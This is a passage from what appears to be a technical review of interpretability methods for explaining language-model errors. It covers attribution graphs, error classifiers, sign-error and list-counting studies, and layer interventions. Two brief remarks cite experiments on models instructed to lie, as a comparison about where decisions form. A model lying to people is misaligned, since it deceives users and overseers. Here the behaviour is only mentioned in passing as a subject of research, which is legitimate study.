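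Pruning can create false differences between the graphs. If the researcher drops all edges in the table smaller than 0.5, feature A disappears from the failing run and feature B from the succeeding one. The two runs then seem to use different mechanisms, although both features act in both runs. Rules that keep a fixed share of the total have the same problem. Suppose a rule keeps the largest edges until they reach 80% of the total. In a graph with edges of 4, 0.5 and 0.5, it keeps only the 4. In a graph with edges of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it keeps all three, so the same edge of 0.5 counts as missing from one run and present in the other. To avoid this, the researcher can list every node that survives pruning in either graph and read its weights from both unpruned graphs.

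Prompt length also distorts comparisons. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows linearly with input length, so ten extra tokens can add about a thousand nodes. The *circuit-tracer* package also limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default. At a hundred features per token, a prompt longer than about 75 tokens would exceed this limit, and its graph would omit features that a shorter prompt's graph includes.

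When prompts differ in length, features with the same function appear at different positions and look unmatched. Counting positions from the end of each prompt aligns the closing words the prompts share. For the rest of the text, the researcher can sum a feature's edges over corresponding spans, such as all the tokens of an instruction, but the sum doesn't show which token mattered.

Features don't correspond between models, because each model has its own transcoder. Relevance graphs can at least be compared by position when two models process the same tokens.

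A researcher can also reduce each graph to a few summary statistics, such as the number of nodes or the average edge weight, and compare their distributions over many right and wrong answers. This needs no matching, but the statistics depend on length. For example, density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. If each node has about the same number of edges, doubling the number of nodes roughly halves the density, even when the model computes the answer in the same way.

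### Relevance graphs of benchmark failures

Tan and colleagues first measured how much each input token supported the wrong answer (input attribution), and turned to the attribution graph only when this didn't explain the failure. Input attribution alone explained most of their IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus cases. In a set of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, it explained 34, and they used the graph for the other 23.

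Two annotators judged whether each picture of relevance explained the error, and they often disagreed before they discussed their definitions. The table gives the number of cases with each pair of labels. The annotators sorted a case by failure pattern only if input attribution or the graph explained the error.

| Benchmark | Cases | Agreement on whether explained | Cases sorted by pattern | Agreement on pattern |
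| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, before discussion | 21 | 71.4% | 18 | 38.9% |
| MATH, before discussion | 16 | 50.0% | 5 | 40.0% |
| EvalPlus, before discussion | 19 | 47.4% | 12 | 58.3% |
| EvalPlus, after discussion | 34 | 88.2% | 24 | 83.3% |

Before the discussion, the annotators had sorted 35 of 56 cases by pattern, so input attribution and the graph together explained about 35. In the later count, input attribution alone explained 34 of 57. The labels changed between the two counts, but on these figures the graph explained few errors that input attribution hadn't. Agreement after the discussion was measured only on coding failures, so it isn't clear how reliable the labels are for the other benchmarks.

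The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. In the itinerary that was supposed to contain no commas, the word "commas" in the instruction did not push against the comma in Qwen3-0.6B, but clearly did in Qwen3-4B. The other pattern was too much weight on an irrelevant token, such as the "(a" in a function's definition when the model needed to write "(min". Comparing two models on the same text makes these labels more informative, because otherwise "too little weight" could describe any failure in which the relevant tokens had less influence than the others.

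Tan and colleagues also hid input tokens, starting with the most relevant, until the model's top choice changed. In 60 failures, this took an average of 1.7 tokens when they were ranked by AttnLRP and 3.7 when they were ranked by a plain gradient. The test counts a case as fixed even if the new top choice is also wrong, so it is good evidence that these tokens drove the error but weaker evidence that changing them would give the right answer.

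Most MATH errors in the table stayed unexplained. For example, after writing "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4", Qwen3-0.6B gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. A graph whose nodes are whole residual streams can show that the final position drew on the base and the exponent, but the mistake lies in the calculation that combines them. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors requires a graph of individual neurons, which they leave to future work.

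In another MATH case, nearly all the relevance went to the marker that opens every input and very little to the reasoning in the prompt. The paper concludes that an inherent bias in the model overrode the reasoning. But attention heads often put much of their weight on that opening marker, so high relevance there could also mean that the method had no better place to assign it.

### A case in which the graph helped

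One prompt asked for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. Qwen3-0.6B repeated it correctly but then wrote "First" instead of opening its answer with angle brackets. The logit gap was −5.25, so "First" was about 190 times as probable as the brackets. The angle brackets in the prompt pushed strongly towards the right answer, so the input tokens alone didn't explain the error.

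In the graph, the relevance of the prompt's brackets and of the word "First" grew at similar rates in the lower layers. At layer 16, the brackets' relevance jumped from 6.7 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First", partly through earlier tokens, including "brackets such as". "First" then made large contributions to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the brackets did at layers 22 and 24. "First" contributed more in total across all layers.

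This shows when the error develops but not why. In the prompt, the request ends with a line break, followed by "First", the start of the instruction to repeat the request. The model had just copied the request up to the same line break, so it may have kept copying. Replacing "First" with another word in the prompt would test this. If the model then wrote the new word, copying would be the likely cause.

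### Where relevance changes most

For the 23 failures that input attribution didn't explain, Tan and colleagues split the final position's relevance at each layer into a part from the opening marker, a part from other tokens, and a remainder they call self bias. They then found the layer where each part changed most. The median was between layers 20 and 26 of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers, for every part and for each of three groups of cases with differently shaped curves. They call this the model's "decision moment" and recommend intervening in the last six to eight layers.

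The late peaks are partly due to the measure. The final position's total relevance averaged 0.66 at the start of the network and 18.85 at the last layer. If it grew by a steady 13% per layer, it would cover that range without any decisive layer, and the largest absolute change would still come at the end. Tan and colleagues also measured only failures, so the same peaks may occur when the model answers correctly. In Campbell and colleagues' experiments on instructed lying, the late layers output an answer that much earlier layers had determined.

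Self bias is also broader than its name suggests. It is whatever the formula leaves after subtracting the edges from the opening marker and from other tokens, so it includes the stream already at the final position, along with any context that heads in lower layers moved there. A high value therefore doesn't show that the model ignored its context.

The three groups, of 13, 3 and 7 cases, didn't correspond to different mixtures of the parts. When Tan and colleagues regrouped the cases by mixture, the new groups agreed with the old ones no better than chance. They take this as a sign that sorting failures automatically by graph structure will be difficult.

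### Larger models and later training

Tan and colleagues ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B, and the gap moved towards the right answer in most cases. Total relevance moved the same way, as expected if it roughly adds up to the gap. More informatively, the words of the instruction did not favour the right answer on average in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but they clearly did in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. In the cases that stayed wrong, the distribution of relevance barely changed with size.

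They also followed Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published training checkpoints. Among cases the model got wrong at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, they found that the wrong token's lead shrank as training continued, and that the largest change in relevance came by step 2,000. Some of this would happen without any learning, because cases selected for being wrong at one checkpoint will include some that were wrong by chance and recover at the next.

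### Classifying steps of reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a classifier can tell the attribution graphs of right steps from those of wrong steps. They trained transcoders for every MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model solve logical expressions, arithmetic problems and GSM8K problems step by step. A program checked the steps in the first two tasks. A larger Llama model judged the GSM8K steps, and people reviewed many of its labels.

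The researchers built a graph for each step, pruned it, and reduced it to a list of numbers, such as the number of active features, their activations and influence, the number of nodes per layer, the probability of the output, and measures of how the nodes connect. A standard classifier (gradient-boosted decision trees) then used these numbers to predict whether the step was right. The graphs start from the model's output logits rather than from the gap between a right and a wrong token, so they describe how the model produced its output, right or wrong.

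The table gives AUROC scores, the percentage chance that a method rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one. Random guessing would score 50. The baselines include measures of the model's confidence, methods that track how the residual stream changes across layers, and classifiers trained directly on the stream.

| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
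| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The graph classifier beat every baseline when it was trained and tested on the same task. It usually lost that lead when tested on a different task, and it did worse than guessing when trained on logic and tested on GSM8K, or the reverse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. Training on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy, so one classifier can learn several patterns, but only if its training data includes examples of each.

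The scores are also too low for practical checking. To catch 95% of the wrong GSM8K steps, the classifier would also flag 80% of the right ones. In the logic task only 0.2% of steps were wrong, so out of 1,000 steps it would wrongly flag about 790 to find two errors. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool and say it takes too much computation for routine use.

The connections between nodes, which distinguish a graph from a list of features, contributed least. When Zhao and colleagues removed the measures of connection, the arithmetic score fell from 92.5 to 90.9, whereas removing the statistics on activation and influence lowered it to 88.3. Influence depends on the edges, so the graph still matters, but its shape seems to add little on this task.

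Zhao and colleagues corrected two errors by changing the activation of individual features. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected the other error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Each result comes from a single example. Because the multiplication feature is so close to the output, suppressing it shows that it promoted the wrong step, but not what activated it too early.

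### Classifying lines of code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to code that Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, wrote to solve programming problems in Python, Java and C++. GPT-4o labelled each line as right or wrong without running the code. The table gives the AUROC scores.

| Language tested | Best baseline | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language |
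| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 51.4 | 79.9 | 55.4 (Java), 53.2 (C++) |
| Java | 57.5 | 68.1 | 62.2 (Python), 58.7 (C++) |
| C++ | 59.1 | 72.2 | 59.3 (Java), 57.1 (Python) |

He and colleagues take the results in the last column as evidence that code errors share universal patterns across languages. They compare the transferred classifiers only with the model's confidence in its top token, which every classifier beat. Against the best baseline for each language, the classifiers' advantage is small, and the one transferred from Python to C++ did slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues took similarly weak transfer as evidence that patterns are specific to a task, and that reading fits these figures better.

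The labels may also make the task easier than it looks. Under the instructions given to GPT-4o, once a line broke the requirements, that line and every line after it counted as wrong. Wrong lines therefore come later in a program on average. The number of active features, which the classifier uses, grows with the length of the text, so a classifier could score well above 50 by detecting that a line comes late. This would also fit the rise in the score from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, which He and colleagues attribute to richer internal activity. Training a classifier on the line number alone would show how much of the score comes from position.

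He and colleagues describe one repair in detail. In a binary search, the model wrote "high = mid" instead of "high = mid - 1", an error that can make the loop run forever. They traced it to a feature in the middle layers that they interpret as a "greedy matching" shortcut. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line. They also report correcting errors by strengthening weak features. As with the arithmetic error, the example shows that a repair is possible but not how often one works.

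### Predicting an error and explaining it

These classifiers can predict an error without identifying its cause. Harder problems may activate more features and also produce more errors, in which case the number of features would predict mistakes even if it had no influence on the answer. The classifiers also don't need information about which token was right. An explanation of the logit gap has to identify the nodes that pushed the wrong token ahead of the right one, show that they acted differently in a comparable case the model got right, and predict the effect of changing them.

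In Zhao and colleagues' plot of the graph statistics, wrong steps fall inside the range of right steps, and only some right steps lie in a region with no wrong ones. They interpret this to mean that many errors are near misses, in which the model carries out almost the same computation as in a correct step. If so, overall graph statistics will miss the difference in most cases, and comparing individual edges between closely matched prompts would have a better chance of finding it. None of these studies built matched pairs from two runs of the same model.

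### Error nodes, stand-in models and frozen attention

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a graph can't explain what they contain. If the failing run went wrong in the part of an MLP layer that the transcoder misses, the trace stops there. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes. The graph does show how large the missing share is. When comparing two runs, the relevant figure is the error nodes' share of the difference between them, since a large error term that is the same in both cancels out.

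Adding the error terms also doesn't guarantee that the stand-in works like the original model, because they force the two outputs to agree on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The effects were mostly in the predicted direction, with some deviations. The 50% match without error terms is of limited use for studying failures, because the test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly. A researcher who wants to explain a wrong answer needs to repeat the intervention test on the failing prompt.

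Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attended where it did. In the graph for the "DAG" example, the word "National" had almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by changing attention patterns. For errors, this could hide the most important step. If a model names the wrong person because a head attended to the wrong name, the graph shows the name being copied but not why the head attended to it.

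Ameisen and colleagues reply that freezing attention patterns splits the problem in two, and that researchers can study what determines where heads attend separately. The paired comparison helps because the part of each edge's difference that comes from w shows which heads moved different amounts of information. Researchers can then use path patching on those heads' queries and keys, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers.

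Hanna and colleagues also point to 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues that adds sparse autoencoders for attention or for the residual stream. Features can account for attention as well. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is the dot product of a query and a key. With the normalisation frozen, the query and key are each a linear function of the residual stream at their position. If the stream at each position is a sum of feature outputs, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In a failing run, misplaced attention would show up as changes in the terms for particular pairs. With a hundred features at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs, so these graphs need pruning too, and a fair comparison needs the same set of pairs in both runs.

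## Whether the located layer controls the answer

Gap curves, attribution tables and attribution graphs all point to particular layers. If one of those layers determines whether the model gives the right or the wrong token, then intervening to change that layer's output should change the answer. This tests only whether the layer controls the answer. An edit that corrects one error may still damage many right answers.

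In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing, which restores one activation at a time in a run on a noisy prompt, with weight editing, which changes a layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer. The layers that causal tracing picked out did not predict where an edit would succeed. This may be because later layers read whatever a layer writes, so editing a layer can work even if it had no part in the original answer.

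Agarwal and colleagues call this the closest earlier result to their own work on plus and minus errors. They asked the same question about changing activations during a run instead of editing weights. The layers they located gave them some control over the answer in four models but almost none in a fifth.

### Where the wrong sign takes the lead

Their preprint covers 3,253 cases from five models: Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The models worked out 4×4 determinants and did integration by parts, a calculus rule that introduces a minus sign with each use. In 1,528 cases the model wrote the wrong sign but got the size of the number right. In the other 1,725 it wrote the right sign at the same kind of step.

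The researchers used the first 1,000 cases to choose which layers to test and kept the other 2,253 for the tests. They set the criteria before scoring the tests, and 23 of the 29 predictions they scored were correct. "Held-out" figures below come from the second batch, and "pooled" figures combine both.

For each case, the study used the logit lens to find the peak, the layer where the written sign had its largest lead over the other sign. When the model wrote the wrong sign, this is the layer with the lowest logit gap. The study's figures for these errors appear here multiplied by −1.

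A peak in the last quarter of the network doesn't distinguish an error from a correct answer. The peak fell there in 72% to 97% of determinant errors, depending on the model, and in 70% to 100% of integration errors. Correct answers mostly peaked there too. On determinants, the share was 86% to 99% in four models and 36% in Gemma, though Gemma reached 94% on integration. On 48 plain subtraction problems, which the models almost always got right, the four models other than Gemma peaked there every time.

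These percentages exclude every case in which the written sign led by less than 2 logits at the end, which leaves 1,023 of the 1,528 errors. In some of the excluded cases the written sign trailed, which should never happen in an exact replay because the models always wrote their top-scoring token. A difference in numerical precision, or a sign spelled with a different token, could explain those cases.

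### A misleading peak

Some errors seemed to peak very early. In the determinant that Qwen evaluated as 323 instead of 83, the gap was −4.82 before any layer had run. At that point, the residual stream holds only the vector of the last token read. In 230 of Qwen's 288 held-out determinant cases, that token was the same pair of closing brackets, whose vector puts minus ahead of plus by 4.87 logits whatever the problem. The gap rose above zero in the middle layers and fell below zero for good only at 95% to 99% of the network's depth.

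For this error, the peak layer was at the very start of the model, while the crossing layer, from which onward the gap keeps its final sign, was near the end. All 28 of Qwen's early-peaking determinant errors showed the same pattern.

Gemma's early peaks had another cause, a preference for minus in layers 5 to 13 that was strongest when the model had just written a minus sign. Later layers reversed it in 17 of Gemma's 33 early-peaking errors, but it lasted to the end in the other 16. Across the five models, Agarwal and colleagues count 26 of 703 confirmed determinant errors (3.7%) as settling before the last quarter of the layers.

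That share is probably too low, because the check of the crossing layer covered only cases with an early peak. A gap that turns negative halfway through the network and keeps falling has an early crossing but a late peak. Phi-4's determinant errors look like this. Their median gap was −4.2 at half depth, −11.9 at three-quarters depth and −22.1 near the end. These errors peak later than the determinant errors of the other four models, but many of them may cross zero much earlier. On integration, Phi-4's median gap was still close to zero at half depth.

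### Layers with a fixed preference and layers that amplify

Agarwal and colleagues next used direct logit attribution to find which MLP layers wrote the sign, and sorted the cases by the sign the model had written. They call a layer a stamp if it favours minus whichever sign the model writes, and an amplifier if it favours the sign the model writes. The table gives the average amount, in logits, by which one late layer of each model favoured minus over plus in the pooled determinant errors.

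| Layer | Model wrongly wrote plus | Model wrongly wrote minus | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, layer 75 | +0.72 | +1.74 | Stamp |
| Gemma, layer 58 | +0.98 | +2.18 | Stamp |
| Mistral, layer 39 | +0.14 | +0.18 | Unclear |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | −1.56 | +0.97 | Amplifier |
| Llama, layer 79 | −2.99 | +1.13 | Amplifier |

None of the late layers the researchers selected had a fixed preference for plus. They suggest that models learn to expect minus because written mathematics marks negative results with a minus sign but usually omits the plus sign from positive ones. In Qwen, the preference at layer 78 was already present in the base model and grew by roughly 40% to 60% with instruction tuning. They tested this on about 50 short calculations in one model and did not measure how often each sign occurs in training text.

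The same layers mostly behave the same way when the model is right, so measuring them only on failures can be misleading. In cases where plus is the right sign, Qwen's layer 75 lowers the gap by an average of 1.74 logits when the model fails and 1.02 when it succeeds. It therefore accounts for only 0.72 logits of the difference between failures and successes, not the 1.74 measured on failures alone. In the same cases, Llama's layer 79 lowers the gap by 1.13 in the failures and raises it by 3.38 in the successes, a difference of about 4.5.

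Llama's layer 79 would therefore rank high in a table of differences between runs, but an amplifier responds to a preference that already exists, so its contribution doesn't show why that preference was wrong. Sorting cases by the sign the model wrote also produces some of the amplifier pattern, because a layer whose output varied at random would, on average, favour plus in the cases where the model wrote plus and minus where it wrote minus. The evidence for stamps is stronger, because a stamp favours minus even among the cases sorted for plus.

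### Removing what the layers write

Attribution measures only what a layer writes, so Agarwal and colleagues also removed parts of the network, starting with attention heads, and measured the gap again. On determinants, the largest change they list from removing one head was 0.46 logits, in Phi-4, and it disappeared when they repeated the test. Yet that head (layer 36, head 33) had a direct contribution of 2.89 logits on the same errors, more than any of Phi-4's MLP layers. In Gemma, removing each of two heads with almost no direct contribution changed the gap by 1.01 and 1.36 logits on the first batch of integration errors, presumably by affecting later MLP layers.

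For the MLP layers, they removed only the part of the output along the sign direction. To get this direction, they subtracted the unembedding vector for plus from the one for minus and adjusted the result for the final normalisation. The table gives the average rise in the logit gap on held-out errors.

| Model | Best single layer, determinants | Located layers together, determinants | Best single layer, integration | Located layers together, integration |
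| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 0.52 | 1.24 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Llama | 1.79 | 4.25 | 3.46 | 7.09 |
| Qwen | 0.46 | 2.52 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

Removing one layer had little effect except in Llama. Removing the located layers together, up to five per model, had a large effect in Llama on both tasks and in Qwen on determinants. In those three cases, the effect was larger than that of removing any of 40 random sets of five layers. In Phi-4, removing the random sets had a larger effect than removing the located layers, and raised the gap on determinants by an average of 2.70.

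Agarwal and colleagues interpret these results as self-repair, in which the remaining layers compensate for a missing one, but the figures can be explained with less self-repair than that. If no single Qwen layer contributes more than 0.46 logits on determinants, five layers whose contributions add up could account for as much as 2.30, close to the measured 2.52. Most of the effect could therefore come from several layers each contributing a part.

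A large change in the gap may also leave the answer unchanged. In Llama's integration errors, removing the located layers moved the average gap from −14.61 to −7.52, about halfway to zero, but changed the preferred sign in only one of the 21 cases.

### Subtracting the sign direction

The strongest test went beyond removal. If h is a layer's output and d the sign direction scaled to length 1, the researchers replaced h with

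h − α (h · d) d

Setting α to 1 removes the part along d. The main results use α = 3, which reverses and doubles that part, so a layer that had favoured minus by 1 logit now favours plus by about 2. They come from applying this change at two late layers per model, at the position just before the sign. The test therefore shows whether a strong push at these layers can change the answer, but not how much the layers normally affect it.

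The table compares where the errors are located with the effect of the subtraction. The late-peak shares are pooled and cover confirmed errors, while the other columns show held-out results.

| Model | Task | Errors with a late peak | Wrong minus signs changed | Correct minus signs changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Determinants | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 70 of 93 (75%) |
| Gemma | Integration | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) | 63 of 150 (42%) |
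| Mistral | Determinants | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| Mistral | Integration | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) | 71 of 91 (78%) |
| Phi-4 | Determinants | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 2 of 137 (1%) |
| Phi-4 | Integration | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) | 0 of 93 (0%) |
| Llama | Determinants | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 74 of 76 (97%) |
| Llama | Integration | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen | Determinants | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 49 of 123 (40%) |
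| Qwen | Integration | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

At least 70% of errors peaked late in every row, but the subtraction changed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs. The 93% comes from only 14 cases. Phi-4's errors were among the most consistently late, yet the subtraction changed the smallest share of them. The researchers had predicted this result before scoring the held-out cases.

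The Qwen figures on determinants cover only 25 of its 73 held-out wrong minus signs. The researchers had decided in advance to test only errors that peaked after layer 5, and the other 48 peaked at the start because of the closing brackets. Where the crossing layer could be checked, such errors settled late, so the misleading peak also affected which cases entered the causal test.

Nine of the 42 changes in Llama's determinants reversed a correct minus sign, which suggests that some cases in the error group went wrong at a different sign from the one being tested.

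A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 pooled cases. This is good evidence that the direction matters but weak evidence about the layers, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to d and would barely move the gap wherever it was added. The researchers also applied the subtraction to single layers in the middle of the network, where it had almost no effect. But the subtraction is proportional to what a layer writes along d, so it changes little at a layer that writes little along d. Making a change of equal size at a layer outside the located set would test location more fairly.

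### A large change in the gap without a new answer

Phi-4 looks less resistant when measured by the gap rather than by the number of changed answers. On held-out determinant errors with a wrong minus, the subtraction raised the gap by an average of 8.96 logits in Phi-4, 4.52 in Llama and 1.00 in Mistral. It changed the sign in 4% of Phi-4's errors, 35% of Llama's and 34% of Mistral's. Phi-4's errors started from an average gap of about −19.5, so a rise of 9 logits seldom brought the gap to zero.

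Agarwal and colleagues attribute Phi-4's resistance mainly to this large margin and to the fact that about 15 late layers jointly determine the sign. The second reason also weakens the claim that Phi-4 is well localised. A peak in the last quarter of a 40-layer model narrows the decision to about 10 layers, which is only loose localisation when the contributions are spread almost evenly across them.

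They also propose that the type of layer predicts the outcome, with subtraction changing the answer more easily at stamps than at amplifiers. Their results don't fit this well. Llama's layer 79 is the clearest amplifier in the study, yet Llama had the highest rate of changed signs on integration. Qwen, the clearest stamp, changed less often than Llama on both tasks. The size of the starting gap relative to the push seems to predict the outcome better.

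### Writing a sign and choosing it

The effect of these layers is clearest in Llama's correct answers. In the pooled determinant cases, the same subtraction turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs into plus signs (74 of 76 in the held-out cases) but changed none of 72 correct plus signs. The pattern was weaker in Qwen, where the subtraction changed 66 of 159 correct minus signs and none of 29 correct plus signs. In Mistral, it disrupted both signs, changing 42 of 53 correct plus signs.

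Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction stands for "minus" and doesn't separate a correct minus from a wrong one. The located layers help write the sign, but the information about which sign is correct must be elsewhere or in another direction. The layers therefore explain the error poorly, even where the intervention changes the answer. The other errors suggest the same. In Llama, the subtraction turned 29 of 68 held-out wrong plus signs into minus signs, because it reverses whatever the layers wrote, including a preference for plus.

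They also replaced one layer's activation in failing runs with its average from correct runs, which repaired almost nothing. Copying the average from failing runs into correct runs broke 79 of 107 answers in Mistral but none of 130 in Llama. The failed repair fits the conclusion that the error doesn't originate in these layers, since they write much the same thing in both groups. But it is weaker evidence than a swap between two matched runs would be, because an average over many solutions doesn't carry the correct sign for a particular term.

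All of these results concern the next token. When models continued writing after the strongest subtraction, their solutions often ended without a readable final answer, so the researchers couldn't score full solutions on a large scale.

### Counting errors that look alike

The sign study compares models on one kind of error. An error that looks the same in two models can also respond differently to the same change. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven instruction-tuned models to count the items in bracketed lists, using the same 1,300 prompts for each model. The lists had 3 to 15 items.

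Qwen-2.5-32B was right on every list of 10 common words but on only 5% of lists of 11, where it usually answered 12. Gemma-2-27B also did worse on odd lengths. OLMo-2-32B concentrated its errors on a few mid-range numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B nearly always undercounted.

When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe trained on the last layer's residual stream recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled counts did so about 7% of the time. Given a list of 11 items and the first digit of the answer, Qwen-2.5-32B assigned a probability of 0.885 to the wrong second digit, "2", and 0.111 to the correct one, "1", a logit gap of about −2.1. The true count could therefore usually be read from the last layer even when the logits favoured the wrong number.

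The model may not use the information the probe finds, because the unembedding may read other directions. Ait Hou and colleagues' probe also failed outside its training range. Trained on lists of up to 10 items, it predicted about 10 for every longer list. Finding the count with a probe rules out the simplest explanation, that the count is missing by the last layer, but it doesn't locate the step that goes wrong.

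### Three analyses, three layers

To find that step, Ait Hou and colleagues looked in the 64-layer model Qwen-2.5-32B for an MLP layer that put the wrong number ahead of the right one. Three analyses each identified a different layer.

| Analysis | Failures used | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP output that lowers the logit gap most | 8 near misses | 62 |
| MLP output that corrects most answers when multiplied by −0.5 | The same 8 | 52 |
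| The same change, chosen on half of the failures and tested on the rest | 102 | 49 (most often) |

The first analysis measures each layer's direct contribution, while the second also counts what later layers do with the changed output. The layer that directly lowered the gap the most was not the layer whose reversal helped most. The third analysis shows that choosing a layer from a few cases can be misleading. Changing layer 52 corrected six of the eight near misses (75%). In the third analysis, the researchers split the 102 failures at random 20 times, chose the best of 16 late layers on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen layer corrected only 20% of the failures it was tested on (standard deviation 6 points).

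The same procedure, scaling one late MLP layer, corrected 25% of failures in Qwen-2.5-14B but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, although both models have the same weakness on odd lengths. An earlier test on eight Gemma failures had suggested about 69%.

Editing Gemma's late residual stream can still change the answer. Subtracting the average state for the number the model wrote and adding the average state for the true count corrected up to 28% of Gemma's failures and 33% of Qwen-2.5-32B's. The same edit reduced Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 35% on a sample of lists it had counted correctly. Multiplying the MLP output in Qwen by −0.5 corrected 84 answers but broke 182. As with the minus signs, these edits shift a preference for certain answers in both right and wrong runs.

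Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to predict where the MLP change would work. They expected it to help when wrong answers were concentrated on a few neighbouring numbers. Mistral-Small-24B had scattered errors, so they predicted almost no effect, but the change corrected 28% of its failures. They conclude that a fix found in one model needs to be tested again in other models.

### Whether to intervene in the last layers

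Tan and colleagues advise intervening in the last six to eight layers because relevance tended to change most there when the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B failed. They did not base this advice on a test that changed those layers.

Both intervention studies support the advice in part. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the sign direction only within the last five layers of their models, and this changed the logit gap in every model. But it seldom changed the answer in Phi-4, and in Llama it made nearly every correct minus sign on determinants wrong. Correct answers also settled late, so a late change in relevance is a weak reason to choose a layer for correcting errors.

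The right window is also hard to carry over to a larger model. In Qwen-2.5-32B, the last eight layers are 56 to 63, which leaves out layers 49 and 52. If we scale the window with the network's depth, the last six to eight of 28 layers become roughly the last 14 to 18 of 64. That range includes layer 52, but layer 49 only at the wider setting.

The logit gap is easier to change in late layers because few layers remain that could counteract the change. For the same reason, success there is weak evidence that the error began there. In Campbell and colleagues' experiments on instructed lying, someone who tested only the last eight layers might well have changed the answer without finding the much earlier heads that determined it.
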